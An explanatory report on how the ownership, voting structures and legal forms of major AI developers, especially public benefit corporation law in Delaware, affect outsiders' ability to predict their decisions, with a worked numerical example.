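# How the governance structures of AI companies affect outsiders' ability to predict their decisions

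## Who decides in a company, and what an outsider must know to predict it

Corporate governance is the set of rules and institutions that determine who makes a company's decisions, whom those people answer to and what they must tell everyone else. In most large companies, shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board hires a chief executive. Companies that build large general-purpose AI models ("developers") often depart from this arrangement. At one developer, a nonprofit foundation appoints the whole board. At another, trustees with no financial stake in the company elect most of the board. Elsewhere, a single founder can outvote all the other shareholders, or the developer is a division of a much larger listed company.

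Some of these departures are deliberate. OpenAI's founders began with a nonprofit because they wanted to develop the technology free of profit incentives, according to the Future of Life Institute, which grades developers' safety practices in its *AI Safety Index*. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, Anthropic ties its legal form to its commitment to AI safety. Developers decide when to release a model, how much to test it first and whether to hold it back. Outsiders try to forecast these decisions, and a developer's structure is one of the few things they can study in advance.

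### The parts of a company

A corporation is a legal person separate from the people who fund and run it, so it can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name. Shareholders provide money in exchange for shares but do not manage the company. They elect the directors and vote on a few other large matters, such as mergers (WTOP News, *GOOG vs. GOOGL*, 2026). The directors form a board, which has the legal power to run the company. The board delegates most of the daily work to officers, such as the chief executive and chief financial officer, whom it hires and can dismiss. The officers therefore normally decide whether to release an AI model, using authority that the board delegated to them and can take back.

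The details are in two documents, the charter and the bylaws. Founders file the charter with a state (most large American companies choose Delaware), and it sets out the company's purpose, its classes of shares and the votes that go with each. Changing it normally takes both a board resolution and a shareholder vote. The bylaws cover procedure, such as how to call a meeting or fill an empty seat, and the board can often change them alone. A promise in the charter is therefore harder to undo than a promise in a blog post. Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against OpenAI's first restructuring plan, applies this distinction in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) to OpenAI's old pledge to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that comes close to building human-level AI. OpenAI has readopted the pledge as a principle but has not put it in its charter, and the group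 believes the pledge won't bind the company until it is added there.

Shareholders' votes need not be proportional to their ownership, because a company can issue classes of shares with different numbers of votes. Suppose a company has 100 shares. Its founder holds 10 with ten votes each, and the public holds 90 with one vote each. The founder owns a tenth of the company but casts 100 of 190 votes, or 52.6%. At ten votes a share, anything above one eleventh of the stock is enough for a majority. If the company then issues another 30 one-vote shares to pay staff or buy a competitor, the founder has 100 of 220 votes and loses the majority. If the 30 new shares have no votes, the founder still has 52.6% of the vote. WTOP News recounts that Google sold one-vote shares to the public in 2004 while insiders kept ten-vote shares, and that it added a class with no votes in 2014 because its founders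 feared that new stock would erode their majority.

Anthropic went further. Its filing creates five classes of common stock and offers only one to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders' class consists of a single share with a fixed 50.1% of the general vote, so issuing new stock cannot dilute the founders' voting power.

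Directors owe the company a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the corporation and those it serves. Loyalty forbids them to use their position for private gain, and care requires them to gather the relevant information before deciding. Courts enforce the duty of care lightly. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest, even if it turned out badly. If a board reads the test results, hears its safety staff argue for delay and votes to release a model anyway, a shareholder who sues over the vote will almost certainly lose. The same is true if the board votes to delay. Since both decisions are lawful, the duty alone gives a forecaster little reason to expect one over the other.

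A conflict of interest changes the position. In October 2026 union pension funds and other shareholders of Meta sued its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and its directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist court for company disputes. They want to stop a plan to issue non-voting shares, which they say would let Zuckerberg sell billions of dollars of stock while securing his voting control (Rutz, 2026, *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*). They also say in the complaint that he "has always been fixated with his control" (Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*). On 23 November Meta agreed not to issue the shares before or during the trial, which starts on 19 April 2027. CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit* reports that the delay also holds up a planned $60 billion share sale meant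 to help pay for Meta's AI spending.

The legal form of a company determines whom its directors serve. An ordinary corporation exists to earn returns for its shareholders, and its directors may favour other people only if shareholders eventually benefit. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people its conduct affects and a public benefit stated in its charter. A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not pay its profits out to insiders, so its directors serve its mission, and the state attorney general is the main party who can sue them over it. In a purpose trust, trustees hold property, such as a block of voting shares, to advance a stated purpose rather than to enrich named people.

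### Accountable, legible, predictable

Discussions of whether an AI developer is "well governed" tend to conflate accountability, legibility of motives, and predictability. A company is accountable if someone outside management can demand reasons for a decision and impose a consequence. Its motives are legible to the extent that an outsider can tell what it is trying to achieve and how it ranks its goals. It is predictable to the extent that an outsider can accurately forecast its decisions before it announces them.

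A company can be predictable without being accountable or transparent. A founder who holds most of the votes and always does what he announces is highly predictable to anyone who reads his announcements. But he answers to nobody, and if he never explains himself, even his staff may not know his reasons.

A company's motives can also be clear before it has made a decision. When OpenAI filed confidential papers for a stock-market listing in June 2026, it said that some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company, but that it wanted the option of going public sooner. In a statement reproduced in O'Brien's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), it added, "We have not decided on timing yet." If that was true, outsiders could not have known the date, because the company had not chosen one. In early December OpenAI was still unlisted and hoping to list the following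 year, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report.

Accountability should often help with prediction, since people who face a penalty for some decisions will tend to avoid them. But it can also make prediction harder, as it did in the case of the Meta lawsuit. A forecaster who had counted Zuckerberg's votes and read the company's announcement would have expected the new shares in January 2027, and would have been wrong because somebody could hold Zuckerberg to account. A forecaster has to predict the behaviour of each additional person who has the power to object.

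### What a forecaster needs

To predict a company's decision, an outsider needs to know the company's goal, which person or body decides, who can stop them, and what the company discloses.

A goal is useful for prediction only if the forecaster knows how it ranks against other goals. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of affected people and the responsible development of AI, but their duty does not specify how much weight each should get. This matters mainly when the three conflict, as when a safety test delays a lucrative release. The foundation that controls OpenAI has a charitable mission, but it also held equity and share rights in the company worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). An aggressive commercial decision by OpenAI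 therefore looks the same from outside whether it serves the mission by raising money for it or is simply commercial.

An outsider needs more than a list of shareholders to find out who decides in a company. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had committed billions of dollars to the company, but Fortune (2023) reported that it could not tell OpenAI what to do because the board did not answer to investors. Outsiders who assumed that the largest funder was in charge would have watched Microsoft instead of the board.

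The person in charge can also change even when the legal structure does not. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory he had co-founded, and became its chairman, as Insider Monkey's *Alphabet (GOOGL)* reported. The *Financial Times* headlined its story *Google shifts AI power back to Brin as DeepMind’s Hassabis steps aside* (2026), referring to Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. A company can make such a change without a shareholder vote or an amended charter, so a forecaster who relied on the charter would have missed this one.

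Even a carefully drafted voting rule can shift a decision from majority holders to other shareholders. Anthropic's seven co-founders cast their 50.1% of the votes through a jointly held company, Founder LLC, in which each continuing founder has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) explains that if the founders cannot agree, Founder LLC casts its votes in the same proportion as the other shareholders. Those shareholders may therefore decide a question that splits the founders.

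An outsider should give weight to a power to stop a decision only to the extent that its holder would use it. A safety committee of OpenAI's foundation can halt the release of a model, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. But nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from late 2026. Directors who had approved a launch as members of the company's board would have to halt it as members of the foundation's. They might do so, because their duties as foundation directors are different and the attorneys general of California and Delaware can take them to court. A forecaster should still put the chance of a veto lower than the committee's formal powers suggest.

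Disclosure limits what outsiders can know about who decides in a company. Legal 500 compared the seven drafts of Anthropic's share prospectus that the company has since released, and found that the first confidential draft contained no founders' share. Under that draft, the trust held control. Outsiders learned of the change only once the papers were public. According to Not For Private Gain, an unpublished OpenAI document from September 2024 apparently defines the exact powers of the company's safety committee.

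xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is a starker case. In April 2023 it became a benefit corporation in Nevada, a status similar to a PBC, and in May 2024 it dropped that status without announcing it. It went on describing itself as a benefit corporation in court until May 2025. The Future of Life Institute still listed it as one in the summer 2025 edition of its index, and corrected the entry in a later edition. If a specialist organisation could be wrong about a developer's legal form for a year, ordinary customers had little chance.

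### Who needs the forecast

Regulators need to know whether a developer will release a model that its own tests show to be dangerous. The attorneys general who oversee OpenAI's foundation can intervene if its safety committee allows such a release for commercial reasons, but by then the model may be in use. OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice of any transaction that narrows the foundation's rights, so they do not have to predict those transactions.

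Customers who build products on a model depend on its developer's rules, so they need to predict whether the developer will forbid a use that it now allows. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns users of Anthropic's model that a subscription gives them no say in this decision, and that buying shares gives them none in practice. Anthropic has removed customers for breaking its usage policy, and its revenue figures include money they paid before they were removed.

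Investors in OpenAI most need to predict when it will list, because a listing would let them sell their shares. People who bought into Anthropic face a different problem. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, citing CNBC, reports that the prospectus warned them that the founders' and the trust's interests may differ from theirs, and that other shareholders will have limited influence. They still bought $81 billion of shares, either because they trust the people in control or because they think the price makes up for the risk.

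Employees have to guess how their employer will react if they speak to outsiders. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers for mishandling "sensitive information", including in work connected to an outside organisation that assesses AI models, according to Axadle's *OpenAI Fires Three Staffers Over Mishandling of Sensitive Information*. At least two had reportedly worked on safety. Some weeks earlier, one of the three had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI gave the handling of information, not the public criticism, as its reason. Colleagues have only the company's word for which of the two is risky.

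An AI company deciding whether to slow down needs to predict whether its rivals would do the same. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to pace the development of the most advanced models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the industry commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the others do. If he is right, rivals cannot count on Anthropic to slow down first.

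### Who controls the five developers in December 2026

- The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI because it appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace them at any time, as OpenAI's *Our structure* sets out.
- At Anthropic, a listed PBC, control is split between the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the directors, and the seven co-founders, who cast 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.
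- Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's listed parent company, whose co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes through ten-vote shares.
- Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, a listed company of which he is also chief executive, through shares with extra votes.
- Elon Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, his space company, which now owns it.

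## Whether a profit goal makes a company easier to predict than a mission

An outsider who knows who makes a company's decisions still has to work out what that person will choose. One long-standing view in economics and corporate law is that companies run for profit are the easiest to predict, because profit is a single number and outsiders can presume that managers want more of it. A mission such as making AI benefit humanity has no such number. On this view, outsiders should find Alphabet and Meta, ordinary for-profit corporations, easier to predict than OpenAI and Anthropic, which have written missions into their charters. There is also a respectable economic case for the opposite view.

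### The case for a single goal

The best-known version of the argument for profit comes from the economist Jensen's *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001). Jensen was attacking stakeholder theory, which holds that managers should serve everyone with a stake in the company, such as employees, customers and suppliers, and not only its shareholders. He argued that a manager with several goals can justify almost any decision, because nobody can maximise two quantities at once unless they always rise and fall together. Suppose a board tells a manager to maximise both profits and wages. Higher wages raise profits at first by attracting better staff, but beyond some point every extra dollar of wages comes out of profits, and the manager cannot tell from the instruction which to favour. He can defend a pay rise as good for the staff or a pay freeze as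 good for the shareholders, and the board cannot show that he made the wrong choice.

Under what Jensen called enlightened value maximization, managers look after employees and customers as far as doing so raises the long-run value of the firm, and they settle every conflict by asking which option adds more to that value. An outsider who knows this rule can in principle repeat the manager's calculation and arrive at the same decision. But Jensen was mainly concerned with how a company should judge its managers, and a board can see company figures that an outside forecaster usually can't.

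In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, committed its members to delivering value to employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) criticized this approach in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, finding that its supporters generally leave the hard questions to directors. A profitable company that already pays enough to attract good staff could always pay them more and cut its dividend, but supporters offer no rule for how much more. They also don't settle who counts as a stakeholder, such as whether directors who move a factory should weigh the jobs gained at the new site against those lost at the old one. An AI developer that promises to benefit humanity has to answer the same question for everyone alive, and perhaps for people not yet born. Bebchuk and Tallarita add that directors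 know far more about their company than outsiders do, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether the directors were trying to balance these interests fairly.

Bebchuk and Tallarita's evidence complicates the case for profit, though, because directors remained easy to predict even when additional goals made their duties less clear. Many American states have laws that let directors consider stakeholders when they negotiate the sale of their company. With Kobi Kastiel, Bebchuk and Tallarita examined the terms of more than a hundred sales under such laws. Corporate leaders had bargained for gains for shareholders and for themselves, but generally not for employees, suppliers, communities or the environment, whether the law allowed or required them to consider these groups. A forecaster who ignored the law's list of beneficiaries and assumed that directors would seek a good price for shareholders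 and good terms for themselves would usually have been right.

Bebchuk and Tallarita think the same holds for benefit corporations, and expect that writing a social purpose into a company's governing documents will do little by itself for stakeholders. They reason that only shareholders elect the directors, and that the leaders' pay and careers depend on shareholder value. This reasoning fits OpenAI and Anthropic less well, since a foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors and a trust elects most of Anthropic's.

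*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) examines these two companies. It uses the term "mission guardians" for people who were not chosen by investors but can override them for the sake of a mission. Benefiting society is too open-ended a goal to tie guardians' bonuses to. Most critics conclude that guardians will give way to founders, investors and staff who own shares, which would make a company with guardians about as predictable as an ordinary one. Fried and Reiter reply that guardians may also go too far and sacrifice profit in ways that even damage the mission.

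The main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For two decades the two sides settled their conflicts in private. Then, in July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. During the fight that followed, several American states sold their Unilever securities, Unilever's chief executive resigned and the company lost billions of dollars of market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently, against the directors' wishes.

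Anyone extrapolating from the twenty quiet years would have expected another private compromise in 2021. Fried and Reiter count the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 as a second case, but they know of only three companies with guardians of this kind. Their evidence shows that guardians can surprise people, but it is little help in estimating how often they will. Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

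### The case for a ban on distributing profit

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann made the opposing case in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) describes his account as the leading economic theory of why nonprofits exist. The theory concerns buyers and donors who cannot check what they have paid for. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* illustrates it with nursing care and with a donation for famine relief in a foreign country. A for-profit relief company could send less food and keep the difference, and a contract would be little help because the donor could not see whether the food arrived. Hansmann called this problem contract failure.

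A nonprofit may not pay its profits out to insiders, which removes one common reason for the people who control it to skimp on the work. A donor can therefore infer something about their conduct from the legal form, without inspecting the work or knowing how the charity ranks its goals.

Jensen and Hansmann both think that incentives drive conduct. They reach different conclusions largely because Jensen assumes that observers can measure what a company is trying to maximise, while Hansmann assumes that they cannot see what an organisation delivers. In Hansmann's case, the best forecast is that an organisation run for profit will deliver too little.

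A customer can find out within a day whether an AI model writes good code, but can't see how thoroughly the developer tested it for rare and dangerous behaviour. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) traces the unusual structures of OpenAI and Anthropic to the worry that a developer focused only on profit would make unsafe choices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told TIME in 2024 that markets handle many things well but that AI also has externalities, which are costs to people outside a sale.

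Hansmann's theory is about sellers who cheat the person paying them, so it does not cover externalities, such as the harm an unsafe model may do to strangers even when the customer is satisfied. A ban on distributing profit removes one reason to risk strangers' safety, but it gives the people in charge no reason to protect them. To expect that protection, an outsider would also have to believe that the people in charge care about the mission.

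Other scholars doubt that the nonprofit form is a reliable signal even in ordinary markets. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* accepts a version of contract failure for donors but argues that nonprofits run for their customers solve a different problem. The distinction matters for AI developers because they now get their revenue from customers rather than donors. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. It also rejects the usual method of comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers personally gain from cheating. A nonprofit manager who can't keep the profit may still cut corners to protect a salary, a reputation or the size of the organisation.

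The ban covers only OpenAI's foundation, since OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic both have shareholders. Their status as public benefit corporations is a weaker signal because it demands so little of them. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that the form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". McDonnell and Rozenshtein think that a benefit corporation can use the public good as a pretext while it pursues profit, and that the form would do little to stop it. If insincere companies can adopt a legal form as easily as sincere ones, an outsider learns almost nothing from the choice.

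Outsiders may also doubt whether OpenAI's military contracts serve its mission. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* says that a company with a charitable parent can present such a contract as an investment in its philanthropic work. Anthropic has no charity to fund, so it cannot easily explain a controversial contract this way. Outsiders therefore learn more about Anthropic's priorities when it accepts or refuses a military contract than they learn about OpenAI's when it makes the same decision.

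Some evidence suggests that companies with nonprofit owners behave steadily. Foundations own many businesses in Denmark and elsewhere in Europe, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that these generally perform as well financially as comparable companies, often with less risk and more long-term stability. But AI developers may be less steady than these businesses. Fried and Reiter argue that the mission of the foundation behind the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk is closely aligned with investors' interests, so the two seldom conflict. They see the missions of OpenAI and Anthropic as sharply at odds with what investors want.

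### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic can show what a known goal contributes to a forecast. Suppose a developer releases a model whenever

(1 − w) × profit − w × harm > 0

Here *profit* is what the developer expects to earn from the release, *harm* is the damage it expects other people to suffer, and *w* is the weight it gives to that damage, from 0 if it cares only about profit to 1 if it cares only about harm. In this example, the profit is 100 and the harm is 50.

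If outsiders know that w is 0, the sum is 100 and release is certain. If they know the profit and the harm but have no idea how much the developer cares about harm, they can treat every value of w between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The developer releases the model if 100 × (1 − w) is greater than 50 × w, which is true whenever w is below two thirds, so the chance of release is two in three. This illustrates Jensen's point that outsiders can follow the developer's reasoning but cannot tell how it ranks its goals.

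Next, suppose outsiders know that the developer cares only about profit but don't know how much profit the release would bring. If every figure between −50 and 150 is equally likely, there is a 75% chance that the release is profitable and the developer goes ahead, so outsiders still can't be sure of the decision. If the range is −100 to 100, the chance falls to 50%, and this developer is harder to predict than the one with an unknown weight and known payoffs.

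The developer releases the model if the profit is positive and w is below profit ÷ (profit + 50), and otherwise withholds it. A forecaster who knows neither w nor the profit has to average over both, which gives about a 40% chance of release for profits from −50 to 150. The last column of the table shows how often a forecaster who always bets on the more likely outcome would be right.

| What the outsider knows (harm is 50) | Chance of release | Correct forecasts |
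|---|---|---|
| w is 0; profit is 100 | 100% | 100% |
| w is between 0 and 1; profit is 100 | 67% | 67% |
| w is 0; profit is between −50 and 150 | 75% | 75% |
| w is 0; profit is between −100 and 100 | 50% | 50% |
| w is between 0 and 1; profit is between −50 and 150 | 40% | 60% |

Knowing a developer's goal thus lets outsiders predict a decision with certainty only if they also know the payoffs, or at least whether those are positive or negative. A mission with a published and credible weight would be as predictable as a profit goal. At a profit of 100 and a harm of 50, if everyone knew that w was 0.9, the sum would be 10 − 45, or −35, and outsiders could be sure that the developer would hold the model back. With the same profit and harm, outsiders who knew only that w was below one half could be certain of a release.

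A vague mission makes a developer's decisions hardest to predict when profit and harm are about the same size. If both are 100, a forecaster who doesn't know how the developer weighs them (w) can do no better than chance at predicting whether it will release the model. If the harm is only 5, the developer releases the model for about 95% of the possible values of w. So a vague mission may barely affect forecasts of a routine product update but make it very hard to predict what the developer will do with a model that is both lucrative and dangerous.

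The profit goal has one advantage in every case. When w is 0, harm drops out of the sum, so the outsider only needs to estimate profit. To forecast a mission-driven developer's decisions, the outsider also has to estimate how much harm the developer believes they would cause.

### Whether AI developers fit the profit model

AI companies' decisions are hard to predict from a profit goal because most of the profit lies in the future. OpenAI and Anthropic lost money for years while raising larger and larger sums. In October 2024 OpenAI was seeking $6.5 billion at a valuation of $150 billion, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein thought that even this might not cover its later computing costs. When a company treats today's loss as an investment, outsiders have trouble ruling out any decision on the grounds that the company seeks profit.

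In *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?*, a personal blog post, Nottingham writes that she had taken free access for students to be altruism, but a law student who works on making AI companies bear the costs they impose on others told her that it was not. A reader who got free Photoshop from Adobe in college added that they were still paying Adobe every month twenty years later. A company could offer free access out of altruism or for profit, but the two motives lead to different predictions about when it will end, which students would want to know.

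Jensen's complaint about stakeholder theory therefore also applies to his own remedy when future profit is a matter of opinion. A manager can defend an early release because it captures the market and a late one because it protects the company's reputation. Israel described this tension at Anthropic, where having the best model on the market brings a clear economic advantage but more time for testing gives more confidence that a launch is safe. How much each is worth in dollars depends on how soon rivals will catch up and how much more capable models will become, and experts disagree widely about both. So two developers that pursue only profit could make opposite decisions because their forecasts differ. Over time a profit goal is still easier to check than a mission to benefit humanity, because outsiders can eventually see from a company's accounts whether its decisions were profitable,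 and no one publishes accounts of the benefit to humanity.

The model also works only if the people in charge pursue the company's official goal. In an ordinary corporation, shareholders can replace managers who pursue other aims, but they cannot do so at Meta, where the founder has most of the votes. He can spend heavily on a project because he believes in it, and knowing that Meta is a for-profit company will not help an outsider predict which project. Researchers may also have their own aims. Nottingham estimates that fewer than a hundred people can lead the most advanced research, and that many of them would not simply join the highest bidder. She offers no data for the number, but if she is roughly right, even a company that seeks only profit has to take its researchers' convictions into account. Anthropic and OpenAI acted differently in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February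 2026, and an analysis on LexBlog attributes the difference to their leaders' convictions rather than their corporate form.

Safety may be profitable. *Why AI safety should be for profit*, a forum post from April 2026, argues that a company can make being the trustworthy option part of its commercial strategy. It cites Anthropic's decision to offer its Mythos model first to a small group of trusted partners, who could find and repair security flaws before attackers exploited them. In the worked example, suppose that a harmful release would earn 100 but drive away customers worth 120. Developers with a w of 0 and a w of 1 would now both hold the model back, so an outsider with the right figures could predict the decision without knowing which kind of developer was making it. The outsider could not tell the developer's motives until it faced a danger that its customers could not see or did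 not mind.

Some writers assume by default that every developer pursues profit, whatever its charter says. Nottingham calls OpenAI and Anthropic "at most mission-constrained profit-maximizers". McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that for-profit rivals can raise more money and attract talented engineers, so a mission-driven developer that wants to keep up will probably have to become more like them. The assumption is a sensible starting point for predicting pricing, product launches and fundraising, where following a mission seldom requires a different choice. It is least reliable for decisions where following the mission would mean giving up a lot of profit, and outsiders have seen few of these.

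### Predictable conduct can still be harmful

People affected by a developer's models might not want it to care only about profit, even if that makes it easier to predict. If the harm in the worked example rises to 900 and the profit stays at 100, a developer with a w of 0 still releases the model, as everyone would expect. A developer whose w could be anything between 0 and 1 has only a one in ten chance of releasing it, which makes that developer harder to predict but much safer.

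Bebchuk and Tallarita, who describe themselves as friends of stakeholders, favour laws, regulations and taxes that make companies bear the costs of harming others, rather than asking directors to sacrifice profit. If the developer in the example had to pay for the whole 900 of harm, its profit of 100 would become a loss of 800, and it would hold the model back even if it cared only about profit.

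Nottingham sees the same attraction in requiring AI developers to buy expensive insurance. Treating them as profit-seekers would force governments to state openly how much liability the companies bear and how much subsidy they receive, whereas a company with a mission can cite it to escape liability. The scheme depends on whether anyone can price the risk. One of her readers objected that even the largest insurers want to avoid this market, because a single AI provider's mistake could produce many claims at once.

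## What public benefit corporation law requires and what it leaves open

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs) under Delaware law, so their directors have a legal duty to consider other people's interests as well as profit. As of August 2026, none of the eight sections of the Delaware Code that contain the rules, *Public Benefit Corporations*, fixes how much weight those interests get (w in the worked example). Outsiders could predict the two companies' decisions much better if the law fixed that weight.

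### What the statute asks of a company

Under section 362, a PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter and state in the charter's heading that it is a PBC. A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction of a negative effect, on any people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. The effect can be artistic, religious, economic or technological, among other things, so almost any lawful business could name one.

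Some companies choose a narrow public benefit. The eyewear maker Warby Parker's is to provide access to products and services that promote vision and eye health, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026). Outsiders can count those products and services, but OpenAI and Anthropic chose broader benefits with no comparable measure. OpenAI Group PBC's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for "the long term benefit of humanity".

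Anthropic has also changed the wording of its charter. The 2021 version, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), referred to "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Neither that version nor the later one would help a forecaster predict whether Anthropic will release a particular model.

Section 365 contains the directors' duty to balance shareholders, affected people and the stated benefit. It does not define balancing or rank the three.

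The same section gives directors legal protection, known as a safe harbor, when they balance competing interests. A decision satisfies their duties to the company and its shareholders if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not count as a conflict unless it would be one in an ordinary corporation, so a director with shares can usually vote on a release that would raise the share price.

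Directors who failed to balance the interests the statute lists would probably not have to pay damages personally. Under section 365, if the directors had no conflict of interest, such a failure is neither disloyalty nor bad faith unless the charter provides otherwise. Many charters excuse directors from paying damages for breaches that involve neither.

Section 366 requires the company to report to its shareholders at least every two years. The report must include the board's objectives for the public benefit and for the people affected, the standards the board chose to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board therefore chooses both the targets and the measurements. The law does not require an independent audit, as CNA points out, and the company only has to show the report to its shareholders.

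A PBC's charter or bylaws can go beyond what the law requires by making the company report more often, publish the report or obtain certification from an outside body. Some companies seek certification from B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses social and environmental practices. These optional promises are informative because a company that became a PBC only for appearances would have less reason to make them.

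### Who can sue

People harmed by a PBC cannot sue its directors for giving their interests too little weight, because section 365 states that directors owe them no duty to balance those interests against others. A worker who loses a job to an AI model, or a family living beside a data centre, may still have a claim under another law, such as injury or nuisance law. The PBC rules also give no role to the state attorney general, who can sue over a nonprofit's mission.

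That leaves shareholders, and section 367 lets them sue only if they hold enough shares. Ordinary corporations have no minimum holding for suits that shareholders bring on the company's behalf, according to a legal casebook on the teaching platform H2O. In an unlisted PBC, the plaintiffs must together hold at least 2% of the shares. In a listed one, they need the lesser of 2% or $2 million worth of shares, so the $2 million threshold applies to any listed company worth more than $100 million.

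At the $83 a share that investors paid in Anthropic's offering, the $2 million threshold is about 24,100 shares. A hundred people could meet it together if each held 241 shares, worth about $20,000. The statute uses the market price on the day of the suit, so if the price doubled, about 12,050 shares would be enough.

The 2% rule is far harder to meet at a large private company. If an unlisted PBC were worth $500 billion, plaintiffs would need $10 billion of its stock. Until OpenAI lists, only its foundation, a few very large investors, or groups of holders who together own 2% can bring these suits. A listing would make it somewhat more accountable, because a pension fund or campaign group could then sue if it owned $2 million of stock, though it would still have to overcome the safe harbor.

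### Leaving the form

Delaware once made it harder to change a company's benefit status. When the Delaware General Assembly created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013, it included appraisal rights, which let shareholders who object to certain changes have a court value their shares and make the company buy them. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still had a section on special votes and appraisal rights for some charter amendments and mergers. Lawmakers removed those rules in 2020, and the same section of *Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) instead prohibits merging a nonprofit with a PBC.

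A PBC can now give up its PBC status through an ordinary charter amendment, which needs a majority of the voting shares unless the charter requires more. The people the public benefit was meant to help have no vote. At Anthropic, the change would probably need the agreement of both the founders and the trust.

In May 2024, xAI quietly gave up its status as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to the public benefit corporation, and outsiders took more than a year to notice. The company had incorporated as an ordinary for-profit in March 2023 and become a benefit corporation a month later, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". xAI began making inaccurate statements in court about its status in November 2024, when it sued OpenAI. In December 2024, NDTV's *Why OpenAI Plans Transition To Public Benefit Corporation* still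 named xAI as an example of a public benefit corporation.

The change came to light on 25 August 2025, when the legal advocacy group LASST and CNBC both reported it. The Future of Life Institute credits LASST. Companies file charter amendments with the state, so the information had already been available for fifteen months. Nevada also requires benefit corporations to produce annual reports, which may omit directors' pay and financial or proprietary information. A missing report gives outsiders a good reason to check the charter.

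xAI dropped its benefit corporation status after thirteen months, so forecasters could not have relied on it for longer than that. Because the company did not announce the change, outsiders could not tell whether it had found the duties a burden or a formality.

### The first ruling on directors' duties

Judges develop much of Delaware's company law case by case, but for thirteen years they gave almost no guidance on public benefit corporations (PBCs). The online marketplace Etsy said in 2017 that this uncertainty was one reason it did not pursue conversion to a PBC, according to CNA. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Court of Chancery issued the first decision on the duties of PBC directors in July 2026 (Cook, 2026, *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*).

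The company in the case, MPower Financing, lends to international students in the United States. In January 2025 it urgently needed cash to meet a condition of its loans. Two of its lenders, who already owned about a quarter of the stock, offered $20 million on terms that also let them convert nearly $109 million of debt into shares. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 at the last funding round in 2021, and the deal would raise the lenders' stake to nearly 85%. Shareholders with more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without a vote, and holders of nearly 30% of the stock sued.

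Under the *Revlon* rule, named after a 1986 case, directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware corporation must seek the best price reasonably available. Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because the statute requires them to balance price against other interests. He thought a court might still examine whether they had balanced those interests reasonably, but he did not have to decide this because the safe harbor protected the committee.

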